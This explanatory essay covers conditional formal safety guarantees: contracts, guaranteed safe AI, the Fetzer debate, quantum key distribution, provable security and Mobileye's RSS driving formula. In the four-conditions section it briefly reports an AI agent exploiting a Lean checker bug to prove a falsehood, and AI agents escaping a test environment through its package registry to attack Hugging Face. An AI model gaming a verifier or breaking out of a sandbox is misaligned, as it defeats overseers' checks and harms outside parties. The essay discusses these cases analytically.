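# Conditional safety proofs and the claim that an AI is provably safe

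## What a formal safety guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a computer program, a chip or the controller of a machine, has a stated property. Engineers write a mathematical description of the system and a precise statement of the property, then prove that the system as described has the property, in a form that a computer can check line by line. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a critical review of security proofs, traces the practice back at least five decades. Since about 2009 researchers have extended it from small protocols to operating-system kernels, encryption software and distributed systems. Some AI researchers want similar proofs for AI systems, an ambition known as "provably safe AI".

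The results of this work are conditional guarantees, meaning proved statements that the system has the property if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions are unavoidable because, as Murray and van Oorschot stress, the proof is about a formal model of the system, while the system itself is physical.

A proof can cover inputs that were never tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), which describes proofs about the code that ships with the Rust programming language, says testing can show that bugs are absent on the inputs tried, while verification rules them out on all inputs "within scope".

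A finite proof can cover endless runs without checking them one by one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe the usual method, which is to find a property that holds when the system starts, still holds after every step, and rules out the bad outcome. Such a property is called an invariant. For example, a 100-litre water tank starts empty. Once a second, a controller reads the level and, if it is 90 litres or less, opens the inlet for one second, which lets in at most 5 litres. The invariant is "the level is at most 95 litres". An empty tank satisfies it. A step that begins at 90 or below ends at 95 or below, and a step that begins between 90 and 95 leaves the inlet shut, so the level cannot rise. The tank therefore never overflows, however long the controller runs.

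The proof is sound, but it rests on three unproved assumptions: the sensor is accurate, the valve shuts on command, and no other water gets in. If the sensor reads ten litres low, the controller will open the inlet when the tank is full.

### The assume-guarantee form

Computer scientists write a conditional guarantee as a contract, a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions about the environment and G is what the component guarantees. Under the definition that *Pacti* (2023) presents as standard, a component implements the contract if it delivers G in every environment that meets A. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes this condition as the formula A ⇒ G, which the component must satisfy. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. A datasheet specifies a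 part's performance within a range of voltages and temperatures, and the specification doesn't apply outside that range.

In logic, "if A then G" is true whenever A is false. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines contracts the same way, so a state satisfies a contract if G holds or if A excludes that state. The tank controller with the faulty sensor therefore still meets its contract when water spills onto the floor.

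An unconditional guarantee can also be written in this notation. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) treats an ordinary specification as a contract whose assumption is "true", which every environment meets. The contract (true, G) therefore guarantees G in every environment, whereas (A, G) guarantees it only in environments that satisfy A.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell out how a contract reaches the world. They separate an abstract guarantee, proved of a model and of the data used to build it, from an operational guarantee, which is a claim about a real machine in real conditions. The assumptions connect the two:

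(abstract guarantee holds of the model) and (assumptions hold) ⇒ (operational guarantee holds of the machine)

Mathematics can settle only the first bracket. Someone has to establish the second by measurement, inspection or monitoring.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for applying this approach to AI. It defines a family of methods with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit. For the tank, the world model is the arithmetic of inflow, the specification is "never above 100 litres",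 and the verifier is the program that checks the induction.

In one formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, a policy π is a rule that picks the AI's next action from what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) falls in a permissible set.

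Every symbol there is a mathematical object. Two further requirements, which the verifier does not check, relate these objects to the real world. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

How much the guarantee depends on those requirements varies with the application. One of the proposal's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification is to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, which is much harder than modeling inflow.

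Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models range from level 0, where assumptions are implicit in the training data, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to level 4, a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. This corresponds to the contract (true, G) and is the only level where the fit between model and world doesn't matter. Researchers disagree about how high a level is achievable for general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

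### Four kinds of condition

The assumptions behind a particular proof can run to pages. They fall into four kinds.

**The world model fits the world.** Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A row-hammer attack changes cells without writing to them. As Murray and van Oorschot point out, such an attack on a verified system does not make the theorem false, because the theorem is about the model. Authors often leave such conditions unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars and robots. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the total, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5%, although a safety guarantee for a moving machine depends on what the machine can detect.

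**The specification captures what people mean by safe.** *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which describes a scheme for binding AI agents to formal agreements, calls this condition "adequacy", meaning that the clauses are enough to secure the protection people wanted. It distinguishes adequacy from the previous condition, "fidelity", which means that the model continues to describe the world correctly. Even with a faithful model, the specification can omit something important. One way to find such gaps is to deliberately break a program and rerun the proof. If the broken program still passes the proof but fails ordinary tests, the specification was too weak. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which reports on verified checkers that AI agents built, names specifications as the main remaining risk.

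**The verifier and the trusted base are sound.** The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved. *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually clear list for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The list includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, the logic and the proof checker. Checkers do have bugs. Kang and Kim recount that a 2026 release of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three soundness issues, one of which an OpenAI agent had exploited to prove a falsehood. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to sign off hardware. The seL4 developers still worry least about checker errors and think the assumptions about hardware and low-level code are much more likely to cause trouble.

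**A safety proof covers a deployed system only if it is the system that was proved.** The seL4 proof assumes that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved, so it no longer applies if a manufacturer adds an unverified driver for such a device. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the thin layer of code that joins verified parts to the rest. The study found none in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough. The proofs held where they applied, and the errors were along the verification boundary,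 the line between the parts that proofs cover and the parts they do not.

Kang and Kim also give four conditions, but divide them differently. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the definitions must mean what people intend, and the "schema" must be adequate. The schema is the set of rules that match symbols in the model to things in the deployed system.

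| Kind of condition | How it could fail for the tank | Kang and Kim's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model fits the world | Rain gets in through the lid | Adequate schema |
| Specification captures what people mean by safe | The tank never overflows but runs dry and ruins the pump | Adequate definitions |
| Verifier and trusted base are sound | A bug lets the checker accept a false step | Sound verifier; consistent theory |
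| Deployed system is the one that was proved | An update raises the threshold from 90 to 98 litres | Adequate schema |

Kang and Kim have a good logical reason to list consistency separately. If a theory proved a false safety statement, some finite run of the program would violate it, and the theory could prove that too, so it would contradict itself. A safety statement proved in a consistent theory is therefore true. But every proof in the same theory depends on this condition, so a buyer or regulator learns nothing from it about a particular product, and it can be treated as part of the trusted base.

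The schema is worth splitting to separate a world model that misdescribes a component from a deployed component that does more than the modelled one. Kang and Kim illustrate the schema with an incident of July 2026, when AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment through its package registry and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but a proof based on their assumption would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. The incident could fit either category, and the line between them is thin. The distinction still matters in practice because different people are responsible for the remedies. Whoever builds the model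 has to make sure it fits, and whoever ships and updates the product has to keep it the same as the one in the proof.

### What the conditions do to the probability of harm

A short calculation shows how much these conditions can matter. Let H be the event that the system causes harm, and let A now stand for the event that all four kinds of condition hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, start from a basic identity of probability theory:

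P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the proof establishes that P(H | A) is at most ε, and that the chance of some condition failing, P(not A), is at most δ. Neither P(A) nor P(H | not A) can exceed 1, so replacing each of them by 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives

P(H) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose ε is one in a million and δ is 2%. The bound is 0.000001 + 0.02 = 0.020001, or about 2%. If the engineers improve the proof so that ε is one in a billion, the bound is still about 2%. If they prove that harm is impossible under the assumptions, so that ε is zero, the bound is exactly 2%. Halving δ roughly halves the bound. δ covers all four kinds of condition, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so δ can be as high as 2% if each has a 0.5% chance of failing.

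The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured δ for a typical verified product. As a rough guide from science, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if they got the scrutiny top journals receive, and they regard the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious error.

The bound is an upper limit, because harm may still be unlikely when an assumption fails. If only one failure in a thousand led to harm, the total risk in the example would be about 21 in a million, which is far below 2% but still about twenty times the risk given by the proof alone. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. They accept this for moderate risks, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. They also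 argue that the exercise is not hopeless even though some doubt always remains, because a second, independent argument for safety reduces that doubt.

The longer a system runs, the harder it is to keep δ small. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that runs for n steps with a world model that is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A policy proved safe relative to that model then meets its specification with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand and the system runs for a thousand steps, that bound is about 90%, so the guarantee does not rule out a failure probability of nearly 10%.

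The proof is still useful because it narrows the search for faults, provided that people know where to look. Without it, P(H | A) might itself be large, and the engineers would have to search the whole system. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, explaining that its proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves people to examine what remains.

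### The unconditional reading

On the unconditional reading, a conditional guarantee means that the system has the property in the world. In contract notation, this replaces (A, G) with (true, G). In the calculation above, it treats ε as P(H), which amounts to setting δ to zero. With the example's figures, the reader believes the risk is one in a million, when the proof and the stated δ support only an upper bound 20,000 times higher.

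Words such as "verified" can lead honest people into this mistake. Murray and van Oorschot think that many non-experts who hear that a system has been "proved secure" take it to be safe against all possible attacks. A buyer may assume this and connect the product to equipment that the proof excluded. A journalist may assume it when shortening a theorem to a headline, and an official may write "provable safety" into a requirement as if it were a fixed attribute of a product, like its weight. Researchers can make the mistake too. Li and colleagues found that many safety results hold only from particular starting conditions, and warn that later users may assume a general property that nobody demonstrated. Even specialists need time to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a week of work on the main seL4 theorem before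 he could lecture on it.

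## How the wording of a guarantee hides its conditions

"Verified" works in a sentence like "waterproof", as if it named a property of a single thing. Specialists use it for a relation, more like "north of". They verify a system against a specification, in a world model, under assumptions, and a specialist who names only the system expects colleagues to ask about the rest. Outsiders have no reason to think there is anything to ask. Ordinary abbreviation can turn a true statement about the water tank into a false one:

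| Statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| If the sensor is accurate, the valve shuts on command and no other water gets in, the controller keeps the level at or below 95 litres | Very little |
| The controller meets the specification "the tank never overflows" | The three assumptions |
| The controller is verified | The assumptions and the specification, so a buyer may think the proof also covers running dry |
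| The tank cannot overflow | The assumptions, and the fact that the proof concerned a model of the tank |

In *Some Notes on Proving Programs Correct*, Pressey (2019) describes talking to software developers about proving a program correct or safe, and gradually realising that they too took the words in an absolute sense. Longer phrases can show that a guarantee is conditional, such as "provable safety modulo assumptions", which was suggested in the debate over automated driving, but the short forms are much more common.

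### Correctness as agreement between two descriptions

Computer scientists were already arguing about this vocabulary in the 1980s. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk to a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war, gives the example of someone who wants a program that splits a number C into two factors and writes the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". A program that always returns 1 and C could be proved correct, because it meets the specification, but given 14 it returns 1 and 14. If the specification also says that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

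Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. It does not show whether either one matches what people wanted or how the world is. Smith's main case was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The radar was picking up the rising moon, which the designers had not thought of. Proving the software correct would not have helped, because the specification would have been based on the same model, which left out the moon. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such a result correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

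The field kept the word "correctness". One likely reason comes up in a Usenet thread, where a programmer complained that conforming to a possibly mistaken specification "sounds a lot less impressive" than having a proof of correctness. Kahn did not dispute this in his reply, but pointed out that correctness is always relative to a specification.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known attack on the vocabulary. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that the very notion of verifying a program trades on an equivocation, meaning that one word changes its sense partway through the reasoning. Applied to the tank, the reasoning would run like this:

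1. Engineers have proved that the program never lets the level pass 95 litres.
2. The program is running in the controller on the wall.
3. So the controller on the wall will never let the level pass 95 litres.

In step 1 "the program" is an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove theorems about. In step 2 it is a pattern of charge in a memory chip that causes a valve to move. Fetzer held that deduction can settle claims about algorithms, but that claims about what a physical thing will do always depend partly on experience. He therefore concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

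Fetzer later made the same point by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

Ten verification researchers replied in the magazine that had published the article. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. Their main charge was that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field had published a claim to absolute certainty about programs running on hardware. They added that many technical papers Fetzer did not cite carefully stated the limits of proof. Fetzer answered that the idea, if not the exact phrase, was in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the most eminent computer scientists of the time.

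The dispute over Hoare shows how easily a condition gets lost in quotation. Barwise (1989), trying to calm the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, objected in a letter that Hoare's sentence had included the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that an ellipsis in earlier drafts had somehow disappeared. Dudley also complained that Barwise and Fetzer had both quoted a later passage on Hoare's principles of programming as mathematics, but stopped just before Hoare conceded that "all the actual evidence is against" them. In another passage, which Rapaport (2012) collected for students in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Hoare limits confidence in a fully verified system by "the reliability of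 the electronics".

Hoare had stated conditions that much of the debate left out. The ten researchers were right that the technical literature mostly stated its limits. But Fetzer had found bold general sentences by leading figures that readers could easily take as unconditional.

### The replies to Fetzer

Several critics answered that Fetzer's objection, if it worked, would apply to far more than software. Lawrence Paulson, who works on computer-checked proof at Cambridge and co-signed a letter against Fetzer in 1989, observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that physics also consists of theorems about mathematical models, and that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land people on the moon. On this view, Fetzer's argument only works against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers don't claim this,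 and they test timing, integration with other software, configurations that the proof does not cover, and whether the verified interface does what they meant it to do.

Paulson also denies that testing could replace proof. An experienced driver can predict from a drive round the block how a car will handle a hill. Software is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

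Barwise had reached a similar view in 1989. He held that no one can prove that a mathematical model fits the world, but that this is normal in applied mathematics, which still yields justified conviction. He called the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification, and he argued that both Fetzer and his opponents had committed it. Fetzer had done so by treating the logicians' model of proof as if it were proof itself.

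How closely a model matches reality depends on what people are modelling. Engineers design computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are good, but models of users and surroundings are much worse. Barwise expected trouble in the same cases that worried Fetzer, such as air traffic control and missile defence, where unusual situations and users fall outside the model.

Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, separates two senses in which Fetzer used the word "program", keeping "program" for the mathematical object and using "code" for what runs on a machine. Fetzer showed that people cannot formally verify code, and wrongly inferred that they cannot verify programs. His objection would still matter in practice if code often behaved differently from the program it came from, but Hähnle thinks this is rare because the tools that translate programs into code introduce very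 few errors.

Hähnle then shows that even "program" needs a qualifier. The example is a one-line Java procedure that adds 1 to a whole number, with the obvious specification that the output equals the input plus one. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. Most verification tools let their users reason about unlimited integers instead, because the exact behaviour is awkward to specify and programmers rarely intend to use it. An engineer can then truthfully report that the procedure meets its specification in this model, although the real procedure fails for the largest input. Hähnle concludes that the proof is as solid as any mathematics, but that the choice of model depends on somebody's purpose. Hähnle also says that some vendors exploit the confusion by advertising whole products as secure when only parts of some programs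 have been analysed.

The shortest reply is a counterexample from Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and one step of logic proves this about real code on real hardware. For the tank, such a specification would be "the level is above 100 litres or it is not", which is true even if a sensor is faulty.

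Ladkin's example refutes the claim that verifying a running program is impossible in principle, but it succeeds because its specification rules nothing out. In the notation of the previous section, it is a contract (true, G) whose G is empty. Whether a system meets a useful specification, such as "the tank never overflows", depends on valves and rain, so a proof needs assumptions about them. Ladkin claims nothing beyond the refutation and adds that engineers must also check that the specification is right.

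Some critics also say Fetzer's argument refutes itself, like using a rule of logic to reject that same rule. On one reading of this objection, Fetzer uses deduction to conclude with certainty that no proof can guarantee what a physical program does. If deduction could never give certainty about physical things, it could not give certainty about that conclusion either. This is a problem for the sweeping version of Fetzer's thesis, but it does little to weaken the narrower point that predicting a particular machine's behaviour requires premises about that machine, which someone has to check by observation.

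That narrower point remains, and hardly anyone in the dispute now denies it. Fetzer (1990) set it out more calmly in an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. He accepted that formal proofs give relative evidence about performance and should be one method among several for judging reliability. He denied only that they give a conclusive guarantee, or that they should be the sole or main method. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with Fetzer for some time, found "effectively none of it" to disagree with. Nancy Leveson, who wrote the hostile letter with nine others, later wrote in the same magazine that formal verification can show only the consistency of two formal models. The blogger egdaylight sets her sentence beside Smith's paper.

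Fetzer's term "inconclusive" can also make a proof sound worthless, much as "verified" can make a system sound infallible. Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist who joined the 1990 thread, objected that the word is loaded because it suggests an experiment from which nobody learned anything. He added that testing gives no conclusive guarantee either.

### "Unconditional security" in quantum cryptography

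With "verified", the speaker leaves the conditions unmentioned. Quantum cryptography has a term of art that appears to deny that there are any.

Quantum key distribution lets two people, usually called Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light. In the original scheme, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice encodes each bit in a photon's polarisation using one of two settings, and Bob measures each photon using one of the same two settings. Both choose their settings at random. They then announce their settings over an ordinary channel and keep the bits where the settings matched. An eavesdropper, Eve, has to guess the setting before measuring, and a wrong guess disturbs the photon. If she intercepts every photon and sends on a replacement, about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep will disagree, so they compare a sample and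 discard the key if they find too many errors.

In quantum key distribution, an "unconditional" security proof is only one that puts no limit on an eavesdropper's computing power. Some researchers prefer the clearer phrase "information-theoretic security". Most other encryption relies on the difficulty of some calculation, such as factoring a large number, and a faster method or machine could break it.

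*The Security of Practical Quantum Key Distribution*, a 2009 review by Scarani, Bechmann-Pasquinucci and colleagues, lists the other conditions. Eve must obey quantum physics and have no access to the inside of Alice's and Bob's equipment. Alice and Bob must be able to trust their random number generators, and they must authenticate their ordinary channel so that Eve cannot impersonate one of them. The proofs also assume that the equipment behaves as the model describes.

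Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues broke that last assumption on two commercial systems, one from the Swiss company ID Quantique and one from the American company MagiQ, in *Hacking Commercial Quantum Cryptography Systems by Tailored Bright Illumination* (2010). Bob's detectors are supposed to respond to single photons, but under a steady bright light they register only pulses above a certain power. Eve blinds the detectors with such a light, measures Alice's photons herself, and sends Bob a bright pulse carrying each result. If Bob uses the same setting as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector and registers. If he uses the other setting, the pulse splits between two detectors and is too weak to register in either. Eve learns the key, while Bob sees no unusual errors, only lost photons, which are normal in optical fibre.

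This attack did not disprove the theorem, which applied only to a kind of detector that those products did not contain. In response, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a scheme in 2012 in which an eavesdropper can operate the detectors and still not learn the key. Its security proof needs no assumptions about the detectors, but it still needs assumptions about the light sources.

National security agencies have mostly declined to rely on the word "unconditional". The US National Security Agency does not recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems unless its makers overcome a list of limitations. The agency stresses that users get the security of the hardware and engineering, not the theoretical security of the physics. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position for government and military use in 2020, and in 2024 the French, German,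 Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly judged the technology suitable only for niche uses at present. China and the European Union have nevertheless invested in quantum networks. Unlike with ordinary key exchange, an eavesdropper cannot record today's traffic and decrypt it later with a better computer, so any attack on the equipment has to happen while Alice and Bob are using it. "Secure against any future computer, if the equipment behaves as modelled" would state this advantage accurately.

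### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers who work with ordinary computers have their own misleading term. In "provable security" the theorem is a reduction. It takes a scheme, such as a way of encrypting messages, and a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be hard, and it shows that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve the problem. In outline:

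an attacker breaks the scheme in time t ⇒ some algorithm solves the problem in time t′

Researchers prove that if no algorithm solves the problem in time t′, no attacker breaks the scheme in time t. Their main evidence that the problem is hard is that other people have failed to solve it.

The security proof for SIKE, a candidate in the US competition for encryption that can resist quantum computers, showed that breaking it was at least as hard as solving a problem assumed to be hard. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a fast method for solving that problem, and they recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one processor core. The proof was still valid, but it no longer showed that SIKE was secure.

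The gap between t and t′ matters too. Suppose the best known algorithm for the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. The theorem then excludes only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁰ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can run quickly. A company could truthfully advertise the scheme as provably secure even though its theorem doesn't rule out practical attacks.

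The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made loose reductions of this kind a main target of *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, circulated in 2004 and published in 2007. They also objected to the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty, and preferred to speak of reductionist arguments. One of their cases was OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for it in 1994, and standards bodies adopted the scheme. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof, which other researchers then closed for RSA with a different argument. Koblitz and Menezes put more weight on long, unsuccessful efforts to break a scheme.

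Oded Goldreich, a founder of the theory they were criticising, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). Goldreich accused the pair of fallacies about what the theoretical results assert and strongly rejected their article's philosophy, likening it in the title to postmodern doubts about science. Goldreich has the stronger case on the value of the research. Researchers could find and repair the gap in the OAEP proof only because there was a precise claim to check, and analysts can use a reduction to decide where to direct their attacks. But defending the theorems does little to justify the phrase. Like the ten researchers who answered Fetzer, Goldreich could point to literature that states its conditions, but most people who rely on encryption will never read it.

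### The pressure to leave conditions out

Advocates of formal methods have themselves tried to correct misconceptions about them. Anthony Hall, an engineer at the British software company Praxis, published *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* in 1990. The first myth is that formal methods can guarantee perfect software. Hall answered that the real world is not a formal system and that people make mistakes in proofs. The second is that the methods consist entirely of proving programs correct, when much of their benefit comes from writing a precise specification. The other five are reasons people give for not using the methods: that they suit only highly critical systems, require difficult mathematics, raise costs, baffle clients and are not used on real projects. An advocate who admits that formal methods can't guarantee perfect software therefore risks giving people another reason not to use them,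 and has some motive to keep quiet about a proof's conditions.

Cohn wrote *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) after working on the proofs for VIPER, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses. Cohn had joined Paulson in a letter rejecting Fetzer's argument, yet held that people can prove things only about formal descriptions of a chip or a designer's intention, not about the physical chip or the intention itself. Cohn insisted that the paper's warnings were cautious and not pessimistic. The formal statement of correctness includes its conditions as the "if" part of an implication, but informal summaries such as advertising leave them out. Cohn wanted anyone calling a system verified to state how detailed the models are, which features the proof leaves out and what the working assumptions about normal operation are.

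Cohn left open why suppliers would resist this. MacKenzie's *Proof and the computer* (1996) studied what specialists in formal verification believe about certainty. It concluded that commerce and regulation "unwittingly" tempt people to claim certainty, and that they must resist the temptation. MacKenzie also found two ideas of proof in use. Logicians tend to mean a sequence of formal steps that a machine could check, while mathematicians tend to mean an argument rigorous enough to convince their peers.

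Suppose two suppliers are bidding to provide reactor shutdown software, and a regulator asks whether they have proved it correct. Both have done the same work. One answers yes. The other answers that it has proved the design correct relative to a specification, for a stated model of the sensors, and encloses nine pages of assumptions. If the form only has boxes for "yes" and "no", the more careful supplier looks like the riskier choice, which could tempt suppliers to leave out the conditions.

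## Mobileye's driving-safety formula, from theorem to headline

Mobileye makes cameras and software for driver-assistance systems. In 2017 three of its researchers published a proof about safe driving that stated its assumptions. The company then gave shorter versions of the result in a summary for general readers, a press release, speeches and its website, and journalists also retold it.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that limit what a self-driving car may decide to do, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof because test driving could not show that a car was safe enough. They thought society would accept self-driving cars only at about one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take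 about a billion hours, or roughly thirty billion miles, and the engineers would have to start again after every software change.

They also ruled out promising that the car would never crash, and promised instead that it would never be to blame for a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it, and forbidding such positions "amounts to staying in the garage".

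### The safe following distance

The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. If the front car brakes suddenly, the rear car takes time to react, may still be speeding up during that time, and only then brakes. In the paper's current version, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. While reacting, the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

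Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the reaction time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². While reacting, the rear car covers 25 + 1 = 26 m and reaches 27 m/s. It then needs 27² / 8 = 91.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25² / 16 = 39.1 m. The safe gap is 26 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 m.

If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it hits the stopped front car at 13.5 m/s, about 49 km/h. The front car stops 78.1 + 39.1 ≈ 117.1 m ahead of where the rear car began. The rear car travels 26 m of this while reacting, which leaves 91.1 m for braking. Over that distance the square of its speed falls by 2 × 3 × 91.1 ≈ 547, from 729 to about 182, which gives the 13.5 m/s. A wet road may weaken the front car's brakes too, but the 78 m gap would be enough only if the front car could brake no harder than about 4.5 m/s².

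The same arithmetic shows what happens when other assumptions fail and the car keeps the same gap:

| What differs from the assumptions | Speed at which the rear car hits the front car |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops just as the bumpers meet |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s², not 4 | 13.5 m/s |
| Reaction takes 1.5 seconds, not 1 | 12.8 m/s |
| Sensors overstate the gap by 8 m | 8.0 m/s |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 7.9 m/s |

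The theorem is still true in every row, because in each crash one of its assumptions was false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the parameters as assumptions, warn that if these fail "the inductive proof breaks", and allow different values for wet roads. With b_min set at 3 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 108 m, which would have prevented the wet-road crash.

The parameters therefore matter as much as the proof. If the rear car can brake as hard as the front car, at 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of only 32.5 m. The paper's first version gave both cars the same braking limit. Cautious values lengthen the gap, but too long a gap holds up traffic. The paper leaves the choice to regulators, and an Intel fact sheet that Mobileye hosts allows the values to vary by situation and country. Engineers have since produced IEEE 2846, a standard that lists driving assumptions of this kind.

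### What the proof establishes

The proof for following another car is by induction, like the one for the water tank. The car starts at a safe distance. At each step it may choose any acceleration that would leave the gap safe even if the front car braked at its limit. If there is no such acceleration, it must brake at the required rate. So at any moment, either the gap is safe or the car has been braking since the gap was last safe. The formula makes the safe gap long enough for that braking to prevent a collision. The car's software only has to check one step ahead, but the guarantee covers the whole journey.

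Other researchers have checked this part. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS rules out collisions, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof covers only the direction of travel, not lane changes or junctions. The team also turned the model into Python code and ran simulated cars with monitors that measured how well the simulation matched the model. Unlike the proof, such a test can show where a world model is wrong.

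Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove two main results for the full set of rules. If all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. If only one car follows them, that car is never responsible for a collision. The second result matters more to a manufacturer, which cannot control other drivers, but it depends on how the paper defines responsibility. In the current version, road users are responsible for a crash if they broke the rules, so a car that obeys them is blameless by definition. The mathematics is needed to show that the rules never make contradictory demands, that software can check them efficiently, and that when road users can see each other, every collision involves someone who broke the rules.

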